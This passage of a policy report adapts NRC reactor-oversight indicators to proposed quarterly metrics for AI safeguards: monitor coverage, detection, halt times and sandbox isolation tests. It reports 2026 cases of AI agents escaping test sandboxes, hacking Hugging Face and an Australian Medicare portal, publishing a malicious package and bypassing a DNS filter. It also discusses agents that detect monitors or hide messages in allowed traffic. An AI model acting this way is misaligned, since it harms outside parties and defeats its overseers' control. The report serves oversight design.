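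The words "could have" make the count much broader. According to the reporting guideline on the NRC's website, many of these failures involve no broken equipment. For example, an operator might discover that a pump would not have survived an earthquake. Because serious and trivial cases count the same, NRC staff could not link the count to risk and gave it no yellow or red threshold.

The counting rules address problems that AI developers would also face. A single event that disables several systems counts once. If an operator believes it has repaired a system and later finds that the system never worked, each failure counts separately. An event does not count if engineers later show that the system would have done its job.

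A developer could count failures of its safeguards in the same way. If a software update stops a monitor from reading one kind of log for a week, that is a functional failure, whether or not any agent misbehaved that week.

### The index for standby equipment

The other five indicators use the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI). They cover emergency power, high-pressure injection (which forces water into a reactor that is still at high pressure), two systems that remove heat, and the cooling water that the other four depend on. The basic formula is:

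MSPI = UAI + URI

UAI is the unavailability index and URI is the unreliability index. Both compare a system's record over the last 12 quarters with a baseline and convert the difference into added risk. In simplified form:

UAI = sum over trains of B × (UA − UA₀)

URI = sum over components of B × (UR − UR₀)

- A train is one of the parallel sets of equipment within a system, and a component is a single item such as a pump or generator.
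- UA is the hours a train was out of service for maintenance or testing while the reactor was critical, divided by all critical hours.
- UR is the probability that the equipment would fail to do its job for 24 hours when called on.
- UA₀ and UR₀ are the baselines, which are standard values for the industry.
- B is a weight from the plant's own risk model. It is the amount by which core damage frequency would rise if the equipment were certain to fail instead of certain to work.

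The result is an estimated change in the yearly probability of core damage. These are the thresholds:

| Colour | MSPI, per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000, with no component over its failure limit |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000, or a component over its failure limit |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The formula comes from the 2013 revision of the guideline. The NRC says operators have used a newer revision since January 2025, and the NRC's list of indicators gives the same thresholds.

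Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has 21,000 critical hours in 12 quarters and one of its generators is out of service for 630 of them, so its unavailability is 3%. If the baseline is 1.5% and the weight is 4 in 100,000, the extra downtime adds 0.6 in a million. If the generator's unreliability is 5% against a baseline of 3%, that adds 0.8 in a million. The total is 1.4 in a million, which is white. At a plant with more backup power, the weight might be a tenth as large, and the same record would give 0.14 in a million, which is green.

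The NRC adopted the index because the same amount of downtime can mean very different risks at different plants. Its staff tested the method for 12 months on 20 reactor units, according to the NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*. A panel from the industry and the NRC makes binding decisions on disputes about whether a plant's risk model is good enough. Once an operator has computed the index by the agreed method, neither side can use a more accurate calculation to challenge the result.

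The failure limit in the table is the largest number of failures allowed for a component, given how often the plant calls on it and how long it runs. A component over its limit turns the system white, so the limit catches equipment that performs badly even when the added risk is tiny.

The index counts unavailable hours from when the operator discovers a fault. If a pump fails three weeks before anyone notices, those weeks add no downtime, although the failure still counts towards unreliability. Copying this rule for AI monitors would be a mistake. System logs will often show when a monitor stopped working, and developers could count the downtime from then.

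### What developers could report

The safeguards that correspond to this equipment are monitors on agents, human review of the agents' work, and the means to halt the agents. Developers could report five metrics on these safeguards each quarter.

| Safeguard | Figure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Agent activity monitored | All agent-hours, including tests and internal research |
| Monitors | Time out of service | Hours in which agents were running |
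| Monitors | Planted test cases caught | All cases planted |
| Means to halt | Halts within a set time of the alert | All alerts that called for a halt, including drills |
| Human review | Outputs a person reviewed | All outputs of that type, such as code changes |

A planted test case is a scripted unauthorized action that staff insert into the activity a monitor reads, to see whether the monitor raises an alert. It serves the same purpose as starting an emergency generator once a month to check that it runs. If a monitor catches 160 of 200 planted cases, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. Developers would also have to publish the number of false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted case but be useless.

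The acceptable time from alert to halt depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. Nuclear operators already work to such limits. For example, a scram counts as complicated if an emergency power line has no power for more than ten minutes. An agent can send a file to an outside server in seconds, so irreversible actions need a monitor that blocks them before they happen. For slower misbehaviour, a halt within the hour may be good enough. Companies should report their slowest halt times as well as the average, which would hide the worst cases.

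Human review is the easiest of the five to report and to inflate. If an employee approves a thousand lines of code in ten seconds, those lines still count as reviewed. Planting faults in the work sent for review would show how much the reviews catch. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that automated research could run faster than people can oversee, and a falling share of reviewed outputs would be a sign of that.

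### A worked example

A safeguard stops an unauthorized action only if a monitor is watching, the monitor notices the action, and a person or system halts the agent in time. The proportion of unauthorized actions stopped is the share that are monitored, times the share of those that are noticed, times the share of those that are halted in time. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Coverage | Detection | Timely response | Stopped in time |
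|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Better monitor | 90% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Faster response | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% |
| Half of the actions occur where no monitor runs | 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% |

In the first row, half of the unauthorized actions get through even though each share is fairly high. This developer would gain more from answering alerts faster than from buying a better monitor.

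The last row shows the calculation's main weakness. Monitors still cover 90% of agent-hours, but unauthorized actions are not spread evenly across them, so effective coverage is only 50%. Developers could reduce this problem by reporting coverage separately for agents with different levels of access, such as those confined to a test environment and those that can reach the company's research systems.

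The first two shares also help interpret the count of unauthorized actions. If monitors detect 40 actions with 90% coverage and an 80% detection rate, the true number is probably near 40 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8), or about 56. The confidence interval above gives a range of 52 to 60, which doesn't account for chance in the count itself.

Human review would add a second layer. If reviewers caught a fifth of the unauthorized actions that got past the monitors and the halts, the share caught would rise from 50% to 60%. This assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the monitors'. If reviewers read only what a monitor has flagged, they will catch almost nothing the monitor missed.

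The reactor index also has trouble with failures that share a cause. An early draft, the NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index*, left common-cause failures to inspectors, along with simultaneous failures of several components and faults that normal tests can't discover. For AI, shared causes may be a larger part of the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. If a monitor runs on infrastructure that an agent can break into, a single break-in could defeat both the agent's isolation and the monitor.

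### The missing weight

The product in the example corresponds fairly well to unavailability and unreliability, but it has no equivalent of B, the weight that turns a failure into an amount of risk.

Analysts calculate B from the reactor's risk model, which traces each way an accident could develop. For an emergency generator, the calculation combines how often the plant loses outside power, how likely the generator is to fail, and how likely the remaining equipment is to also fail. St. Germain (2014) notes in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* that losing outside power accounts for over 70% of the estimated overall risk at some American plants, so a faulty generator there would matter a great deal.

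An AI developer could estimate how often its agents take unauthorized actions and how many of those get past its safeguards. But there is no accepted way to estimate how likely a missed action is to lead to a catastrophe. A missed action might delete a test file or copy the model's weights to a stranger's server. Without an estimate of that likelihood, there is no baseline risk for calculating whether a fall in coverage from 99% to 98% is trivial or alarming, or where the yellow and red thresholds should go.

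The failure limit can turn an indicator white without any estimate of risk, but it still depends on knowing how often such equipment normally fails. According to St. Germain, such figures come from a shared industry database to which every American plant reports equipment failures. In 2014 it covered about 140,000 key components. Every quarter the industry passes the data to a national laboratory, which publishes averages without identifying individual failure reports.

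AI developers could pool data on their monitoring failures on the same terms as nuclear plants, and confidentiality would be less of an obstacle than they might claim. The averages would be less useful, though, because developers replace their monitors and agents far more often than plants replace their pumps.

Regulators could instead accept one threshold set by judgement, as the NRC did for functional failures. Industry may object. Riti argues for dropping the indicator for complicated scrams partly because its threshold has no basis in risk calculations. His stronger argument is that another indicator already counts every scram. An AI developer could not make that argument about its monitors, because no other published figure covers them.

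### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face incident contain the most detailed public evidence on how a developer's monitors performed, and they show that good detection can achieve very little. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Staff traced that alert to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. The main attack began on 8 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

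The company had at least 11 days between a correct alert and the main attack, but the response failed. A test with planted cases might well have given the monitoring tool a good score, yet in the worked example a response rate of zero makes the whole product zero.

Coverage also failed, because OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards. Its technical report (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that the safeguards it uses in production, which covered its customers, would have detected the incident as unsafe. A single company-wide coverage figure might have looked excellent that month, because products used by millions of people would have dominated it. The conclusion about production safeguards also deserves some caution, since OpenAI reached it after studying the attack, and its staff had not acted on the alerts they did receive.

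OpenAI has since announced a target that could become a threshold. Automated monitors should notify its safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and an employee who can't respond quickly enough should pause the activity. The company could report each quarter how often it met the 30-minute target. This would measure only how long it took to notify staff, so the time until the agent stopped would need a separate figure.

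The company also plans to rely more on monitoring its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons through a task before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who examined the incident from outside OpenAI, found that AI-written analysis of it often missed key details, was wrong or was hard to understand. The article's conclusion that chain-of-thought monitoring may not work very well goes further than this evidence allows, because noticing that something looks wrong is easier than explaining a complicated attack. But a confusing or mistaken explanation would slow down the person who has to decide whether to halt the agents.

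Chain-of-thought monitoring also works only if the text reflects what the model will do. Training can weaken that link, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write it without changing its behaviour. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models this way, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the Mythos Preview incident had changed the final model's reasoning. A detection rate measured on an older model may therefore not hold for its successor.

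These disclosures describe particular failures and plans. No developer appears to publish any of the five figures every quarter, although state laws already call for regular reports that could include them. Delaney and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use nearly the same words to call for reports on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They list monitoring and oversight systems among the topics to report. The laws give developers wide discretion over what the reports contain, so a company could comply by describing its monitors without saying how often they work.

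### When the agent can detect the monitor

An AI agent may be able to tell that a monitor is present and act differently because of it, just as a model may behave better under evaluation. This affects the five figures in different ways.

Coverage, downtime and halt times describe the developer's own systems, so they stay valid as long as the agent can't tamper with the logs. Coverage matters more when an agent avoids misbehaving where it is watched, because it may still misbehave elsewhere. A developer with 95% coverage might then see almost no unauthorized actions and wrongly conclude that its agents rarely take them.

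The detection rate is less reliable. People write the planted cases, so the cases will tend to resemble misbehaviour that somebody has already seen. The rate should be a fair estimate for unauthorized actions that are clumsy or careless, as most may be. For an agent that hides what it is doing, the true rate will probably be lower, and planted cases alone can't show by how much. The NRC's draft left it to inspectors to find faults that normal tests can't discover, and a hidden action is a fault of that kind.

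To make the figure harder to game, developers can have a separate team with full knowledge of the monitor try to slip unauthorized actions past it each quarter, and publish that team's success rate next to the ordinary one. Delaney and colleagues likewise argue that claims about monitoring are strongest when developers regularly test them against an adversary. The result holds only for opponents about as skilled as the team, so it becomes less useful as models surpass their testers. Developers also need to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, since a model trained to avoid alerts may trigger fewer of them without misbehaving any less.

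### The verdict

Mitigating systems can be partly measured. Developers could start reporting coverage, downtime and halt times from their existing logs, and detection rates once they run planted tests. Outsiders would need access to the logs and the test cases to check the results. Any threshold would have to rest on judgement, as the threshold for functional failures does. Developers would need to measure the detection rate again for every new model, and it would still be weak evidence of whether monitors would catch an agent that was trying to hide.

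## Barrier integrity: what keeps a model contained

If monitors fail or staff leave alerts unanswered, limits on what the agent can do still limit the harm. For example, its test machine may have no route to the internet, or it may not have the password to somebody else's server. In a reactor, the barrier integrity cornerstone covers the structures that still hold when other systems have failed. The NRC publishes two indicators for this cornerstone, and neither covers the containment building.

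### Two indicators for three barriers

The two indicators cover the fuel cladding and the reactor coolant system boundary, which consists mainly of the reactor vessel and the pipes that carry the cooling water.

Operators check the cladding by measuring radioactivity in the cooling water, since a defect in the cladding lets radioactive material into the water. They check the coolant boundary by measuring how much water leaks out, in gallons per minute. According to the NRC, both indicators use the same formula:

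indicator = highest monthly reading × 100 ÷ limit in the plant's technical specifications

The technical specifications are operating limits that form part of a plant's licence. Each indicator turns white above 50% of the limit and yellow above 100%. If a plant's limit is 10 gallons a minute and it leaked 6 gallons a minute in its worst month, its indicator is at 60%, which is white. The indicators have no red band, because the specifications would require the plant to shut down soon after it exceeded the limit.

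These thresholds were easier to set than the ones for scrams. Each plant already had a limit and was taking the readings, so staff needed neither fleet data nor a model of core damage. But plants usually run so far below their limits that they would rarely cross even the 50% threshold.

The leakage indicator also covers only identified leakage, which is water from sources the operator has located. Under the broader definition in the NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Leakage*, operators report the highest value for each category of leakage.

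### Why containment has no indicator

The NRC tried an indicator for containment during the pilot of the ROP. Operators reported the containment building's leak rate as a fraction of the rate its design allows. Staff then dropped the measure because the data were inconsistent and infrequent.

The inconsistency came from the timing of leak tests on the valves that close off pipes through the containment wall. Plants run these tests while the reactor is down for refuelling. Some tested at the start of the outage, before repairing anything, and others at the end. By then leaking valves may already have been repaired, so the result is a poor guide to how well the building was sealed while the reactor was running.

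The rules called for three tests of the whole building every ten years, according to the NRC's *Gap Analysis of the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP)*, and operators who adopted an alternative scheme could run as few as one. They could also extend the interval for many individual valves and seals to five years. A quarterly indicator would therefore have repeated the same figure for years.

The gap analysis followed a public meeting in April 2010, where the NRC and the industry agreed to look for gaps in oversight before putting resources into new indicators. Staff reconsidered containment leakage as an indicator and again rejected it, because operators can satisfy the testing rules in too many ways for a standard measure to work.

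Inspectors cover containment instead, reviewing the leak tests of its isolation valves under a baseline procedure on testing and maintenance. They grade containment findings by large early release frequency, the estimated yearly probability of a major release before people nearby can get to safety. The limits are ten times lower than those for core damage, so the white band ends at a rise of 1 in 1,000,000 a year instead of 1 in 100,000.

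### A hole in the reactor vessel head

The worst known barrier failure under the ROP happened in the coolant boundary, which does have an indicator. In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor vessel head, the reactor's steel lid, when the nozzle tipped. They examined the metal around it and found a cavity covering 20 to 30 square inches. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the cavity went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the cooling water.

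The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress by what is now the Government Accountability Office. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and its back-up systems would have had to prevent a meltdown. The cause was boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through a crack in the nozzle, turned to steam and left the acid on the steel.

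The plant's ratings did not reflect this damage. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a 2011 review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes an April 2002 public meeting, about a month after the discovery, where the NRC presented its assessment of the previous year. Davis-Besse was in the first column of the Action Matrix, and the NRC rated it among the best plants in the country. A plant must have all green results to be in that column, so both barrier indicators must have been green while acid was eating through one of the barriers.

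A stricter threshold would probably not have helped. Tests had shown that boric acid solutions can corrode about 4 inches of steel a year, at leak rates far below the usual limit and too small for the plants' detection systems to measure directly. At that speed the acid would get through the head in about 20 months, and Davis-Besse ran for nearly two years between its refuelling outage in the spring of 2000 and its shutdown in February 2002. GAO thought the corrosion had probably taken several years, so the actual rate was probably lower.

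NRC inspectors at the plant also knew of acid deposits on the vessel head and of air monitors clogged with them, but they didn't recognise what these meant or fully pass the information on. In 1993 the NRC and the industry had considered this kind of corrosion and concluded that operators would notice a leaking nozzle before it did much damage. The NRC also encouraged plants to install more sensitive leak detection, but none did.

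After another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until March 2002. NRC staff prepared an order to close the plant sooner, then settled for mid-February. GAO's consultants found that the risk estimate behind this compromise was too low, and that even that estimate exceeded the levels the agency generally accepts. The NRC and the owner negotiated the shutdown date because no indicator had crossed a threshold.

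### How a green rating can sustain itself

Davis-Besse's good reputation also made it less likely that inspectors would find the problem. The NRC's task force found that the agency had spent significantly fewer inspection hours there in 1999 than at other single-reactor plants in the region, and that inspector posts had been vacant for long periods while staff dealt with plants that looked worse. UCS argues that fewer inspections led to fewer findings, which kept the rating high and justified even fewer inspections.

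The older system is partly to blame, since the ROP began only in April 2000, but the ROP did not correct the error in its first two years. In March 2001 an NRC team concluded that Davis-Besse was properly identifying and resolving its problems, but in August 2002 the agency refused to let the plant restart until it had fixed its programme for doing so. UCS also claims that the region had to give good grades because it lacked the inspectors for another problem plant. Its evidence is circumstantial, and for similar cases elsewhere it relies on unnamed NRC insiders.

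The same review describes a case where the ROP worked. At Palo Verde in Arizona, indicators and inspection findings showed a decline early, but the owner dismissed them as isolated events. Further inspections found more problems, until the owner replaced the plant's senior managers and performance recovered. The ratings can therefore detect a decline that the programme measures or that inspectors look for. At Davis-Besse, no indicator could register the decline, and inspectors saw signs of it but did not understand them.

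UCS also cites a 2006 GAO investigation that found indicators were green more than 99% of the time. A rating that almost every plant gets in almost every quarter is weak evidence that any particular plant is sound.

### What the NRC changed

The task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency's senior managers endorsed all but two in November 2002, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC required more extensive examinations of vessel heads, gave inspectors more training and later added the flags for cross-cutting issues.

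The NRC lists no significant change to either barrier indicator. In 2010 its staff also rejected a proposed count of leaks in the coolant boundary, arguing that the leak rate already covered the same attribute. Davis-Besse casts doubt on that argument, because the dangerous leak there was too small to affect the rate much. However, a count would also have missed it, since nobody had found the leak.

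GAO concluded that the NRC had no plans to fix three underlying weaknesses in how it spots early signs of decline, decides whether to shut a plant down, and follows up on incidents. The NRC rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, including one for better ways to identify problems early. In its reply to a draft, NRC (2004) objected that GAO had not given a balanced account of the NRC's actions.

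### Barriers around an AI agent

AI developers rely on three main barriers when they test or train agents:

- Isolation of the environment. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computer system that contains only practice files and practice targets.
- Network limits. Rules determine which outside addresses the sandbox can contact, if any.
- Access permissions. The agent holds only the accounts, passwords and keys that it needs for the task, so it can't log in to other systems even if it can reach them.

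Like reactor barriers, the barriers that contain an AI agent should hold whether or not a monitor detects anything. Measures that protect a model's weights from theft belong to the security cornerstone.

All three matter most in cyber evaluations. Developers ask an agent to break into practice targets to find out how capable it is, so an agent that escapes is already trying to attack something.

### The breaches of 2026

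The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious package that Mythos 5 placed on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. The agents could reach real systems from tests that should have confined them to practice ones. The earliest breach happened in April, at least three months before the public learned of it. Anthropic may have known sooner, so a useful report would give the date of discovery as well as the date of disclosure.

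Meta and Google also had breaches during evaluations in 2026, and Google's involved three companies. Together with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, these cases make it unlikely that one developer's carelessness is the cause.

*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September, during training, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on DNS, the internet's directory of names, and sent a query to a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI halted the training run, so it must have noticed the breach during the run, much sooner than the public learned of Anthropic's.

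Within days OpenAI also paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. The pause resembles the shutdown that a reactor's technical specifications require, but a reactor operator knows in advance which reading will force a shutdown, while OpenAI chose to pause after the fact.

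### Whether isolation leaks before it breaks

Operators can usually track the leak rate of a coolant pipe. If the rate rises from 5% of the limit to 15% over several months, they have time to find the source.

A mistake in a network rule produces no such reading. It opens a route out of the sandbox as soon as somebody saves the wrong setting, but the sandbox runs as usual until an agent uses that route. The developer may then learn of the opening only when they learn of the harm, or later.

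This contrast has exceptions. The leak at Davis-Besse was too small to measure, and it was also discovered all at once. The task force's reference summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes the discovery as chance. AI isolation sometimes leaks before a serious failure, as when OpenAI's staff noticed models under test reaching the open internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent may use an opening many times for harmless purposes, such as looking up documentation, before it or another agent does damage.

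Developers could therefore measure something close to a leak rate by recording every connection that leaves a sandbox and separating those they can explain from those they can't. Traffic to approved sites corresponds to identified leakage. The limit for unexplained connections should be zero, so developers couldn't report them as a percentage of the limit, but they could report a count per 1,000 sandbox-hours. The count would miss an agent that hides a message in approved traffic. For example, if a test allows agents to use a public software library, an upload to the library might pass for normal use.

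### One error, several barriers

The cavity at Davis-Besse did not damage the fuel cladding or the containment building. Reactor barriers are separate structures made of different materials, and corrosion in one doesn't spread to the others.

The barriers that contain an AI model are mostly settings, and developers often keep the settings for network access, credentials and logging in one template that they copy for each new test. Suppose each of three barriers fails in 1 of every 100 sandboxes, for unrelated reasons. All three would then fail together in 1 of every 1,000,000 sandboxes. If a faulty template also disables all three at once in 1 of every 1,000 sandboxes, the combined failure becomes about 1,000 times as likely, but the failure rate of each barrier rises only from 1.0% to about 1.1%.

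Separate indicators for the three barriers would barely reflect this change. Developers would also have to report how many sandboxes had two or more barriers open at the same time, because that number shows whether the barriers are independent.

Developers could also make the barriers more independent. One team could control the outer firewall and another could write the tests, with neither able to change the other's settings. For the most dangerous evaluations, a developer could use machines with no physical connection to the internet. This would be slower and more expensive, and wouldn't suit tests where the agent needs live online tools.

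### Isolation tests, audits and logs

Scheduled isolation tests are the most promising available measure. A script inside the sandbox tries to reach addresses that should be closed and to use accounts that should not work, and the developer reports the share of sandboxes that failed. The script can run before every evaluation and repeat every hour, whereas a whole containment building may be tested only once in ten years, too rarely for the containment indicator to be useful.

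The other problem with containment tests does apply to AI sandboxes. If 12 of 4,000 sandboxes fail on the first attempt, the failure rate is 0.3%. If staff repair those 12, test again and report only the final result, the reported rate is zero. Every developer would have to report the result from before any repair, or the figures would be as hard to compare as the plants' leak test results were.

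A script also tests only the openings that its writers thought of. The filter OpenAI had on 20 September might have passed a script that checked only whether it blocked forbidden names. People or AI agents who know the sandbox and try to get out would find more openings.

Counts of misconfigurations per audit are harder to interpret. In 2010 the NRC considered a similar measure, the percentage of routine coolant system inspections that found a flaw serious enough for engineers to assess against industry standards. Staff decided that a higher percentage would not necessarily mean declining performance. They had the same doubt about reactor operators' examination results, since a high failure rate could come from poor training or an unusually demanding examination. A developer with many misconfigurations may likewise have careless engineers or thorough auditors. An outside auditor who applied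 the same checklist to a random sample at every developer would remove much of this ambiguity.

Logs of blocked connections would be the easiest to collect and the least informative. Ordinary software often tries to check for updates, so most blocked attempts are routine. A rise could come from agents testing their limits more often or from a stricter filter. The log also omits the attempts that got through. A sudden fall to zero may be the most useful signal, because it suggests that the filter or the log has stopped working.

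### Measurable in part

Barrier integrity has a clear counterpart in AI, and developers could measure some of it soon. The best candidate indicator is the share of all training and evaluation sandboxes that fail their first isolation test, reported with the number of sandboxes that have more than one barrier open. An outsider could easily check it by running the same script in randomly chosen sandboxes. No developer appears to publish such a figure.

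Setting a threshold is easier here than for monitors or unauthorized actions, because the NRC bases its barrier indicators on limits written in advance, which are only indirectly linked to risk. A developer could commit to blocking any cyber evaluation whose sandbox fails the test, and to stopping a run if a barrier opens partway through. For less dangerous work, a regulator would have to use judgement to set a tolerable failure rate.

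Openings that nobody has thought to test for stay unmeasured, and the NRC's rule leaves them to inspectors. For AI, these inspectors would need the skill to attempt an escape themselves and access to the sandboxes that developers actually use. They should also inspect developers whose results are always green as often as other developers, since Davis-Besse received fewer inspections during the years when it needed them most.

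## Emergency preparedness: drills and the time taken to report

When the barriers also fail, protecting the public depends on people outside the plant hearing about the accident in time to act. The emergency preparedness cornerstone covers whether operators can carry out their emergency plans. Its indicators rely heavily on drills because serious emergencies are rare. American plants classify emergencies at four levels, which NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* lists from least to most serious: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency.

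### Three indicators of readiness

The main indicator, drill and exercise performance, scores three tasks: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, and recommending protective action such as sheltering or evacuation. The formula is:

drill performance = (timely and accurate classifications, notifications and recommendations × 100) ÷ all opportunities to make them

The indicator covers drills, exercises and real events over the last eight quarters. NRC staff estimated that a plant with one reactor has about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over the whole period. Such a plant stays green with up to 12 failures and turns yellow with more than 36. Staff had planned a separate indicator for each task, but 60 opportunities a year were too few to divide among three indicators.

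| Indicator | What operators report | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and exercise performance | Share of the three tasks done on time and accurately | Below 90% | Below 70% |
| Drill participation | Share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the last eight quarters | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| Facility and equipment readiness | Times in a quarter that a fault stopped an essential emergency function for more than 168 hours with no substitute in place | 1 or more | 3 or more |

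The participation indicator makes the drill score harder to manipulate. Without it, an operator could rehearse the same small team several times a year and score only the last drill. The industry objected that no regulation required anyone to take part in a drill, while some NRC inspectors thought the 80% threshold was too lenient to mean much.

Until January 2025 the third indicator was alert and notification system reliability, the percentage of sirens around a plant that worked in scheduled tests. Plants have been replacing their sirens with a federal system that can send warnings to mobile phones. A plant without sirens has no siren data to report, as NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Frequently Asked Question 22-01* (2022) points out, so the indicator covered fewer and fewer plants.

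When the NRC first designed the programme, its staff rejected an indicator for the status of emergency facilities because plants defined it differently and judged success subjectively. The 2025 version avoids these problems by counting only a complete loss of an essential function that lasts more than a week after discovery, with no substitute in place.

### Thresholds without a risk model

None of these indicators measures how likely an accident is. A badly run reactor could have an excellent emergency team. Because the indicators measure practice, NRC staff could set thresholds without a model of how accidents develop. But the indicators have no red band, because nothing links a drill score to the point where a plant should shut down.

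NRC staff based the 90% threshold on reports of exercises that the agency had inspected from 1994 to 1997. They assumed ten opportunities in each exercise and counted an opportunity as a success unless inspectors had recorded a problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96%. They subtracted one standard deviation, 9.7 percentage points, and rounded up to 90%. For the yellow threshold they subtracted three standard deviations, which gave 67%, and rounded up to 70%.

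The 9.7 is the square root of the success rate, which is not a valid standard deviation, and the NRC concedes that the analysis lacked rigour. If failures were independent, the standard deviation over 120 opportunities would be about 1.7 points, so a plant of average skill would almost never fall below 90% by chance. Failures probably cluster in bad drills, which would make the true variation larger. A group of experts from the NRC, the states and the industry still accepted 90% as a high standard. AI regulators could set a first threshold in the same way, using a few years of rough data and a panel's judgement.

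Operators can also improve their score by holding more drills. A plant with 15 failures in 120 opportunities scores 87.5%, which is white. If it adds drills with 40 more opportunities and its staff get them all right, it scores 90.6% and returns to green. Some people at the NRC worried that this would make the number less meaningful, but the agency decided it was an advantage because the extra drills make staff better at the job.

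Operators mostly grade their own drills, but NRC inspectors independently observe a full exercise every two years, including the operator's critique of it afterwards.

### Fifteen minutes to declare, fifteen to notify

The operator assesses the accident, notifies state and local agencies, and recommends what the public should do. State and local officials decide whether to order an evacuation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews their plans under *44 CFR Part 350*, as reproduced by Lexaris. The NRC assesses the operator's plan and relies on FEMA's findings for the state and local plans, according to the federal rules on eCFR.

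With the siren indicator no longer in use, all three indicators concern the operator. A report prepared for the NRC proposed drill-based indicators for the surrounding jurisdictions, with closer oversight of those that missed their targets.

The NRC's emergency planning rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*, requires operators to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after the plant's instruments or other signs show that one exists, and to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes. Those agencies need a system that can alert people within about ten miles of the plant in roughly 15 minutes more. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response*, in a general emergency the operator must also inform the NRC as soon as possible, and complete all its notifications within an hour of determining that the accident could affect the public.

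The rule guards against delay in two ways. Operators may not treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the plant to avoid declaring an emergency. Each plant also sets emergency action levels in advance, such as a certain pressure in the containment building, at which staff declare each class of emergency. The operator agrees the initial levels with state and local authorities, the NRC approves them, and the operator reviews them with the state and local authorities every year.

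The 15-minute limit for notification rests on an old assumption that a release could begin within 30 minutes. In 2025 the NRC agreed to consider whether the limit is still appropriate, according to a summary of the agency's notice, PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025). It was responding to a petitioner who argued that long evacuations can kill many more people than the radiation would. The NRC's wider package of proposed rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would also remove some of the more prescriptive emergency requirements.

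### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

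Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives this sequence of the events that followed, from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
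| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

The email came 83 days after the breach by either the American or the Australian calendar. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days because that combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August, so it took up to 54 of the 83 days to detect it and at least 29 more to notify the agency.

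The two delays had different causes. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of evaluation and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Better monitors in June might have shortened the 54-day delay, but they would not have shortened the 29-day delay, which came after OpenAI's staff had recorded the breach.

Services Australia took the portal offline 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it during that time. The agency accounted for five of those days. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the email sat unread for about 35 hours, and staff then needed the weekend and two working days to confirm the flaw.

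The harm was small, and a general emergency at a reactor is a poor comparison. But the 15-minute limit for notifying state and local agencies applies even to an unusual event, the lowest of the four classes, so low severity alone would not excuse a reactor operator from reporting promptly.

### OpenAI's explanation

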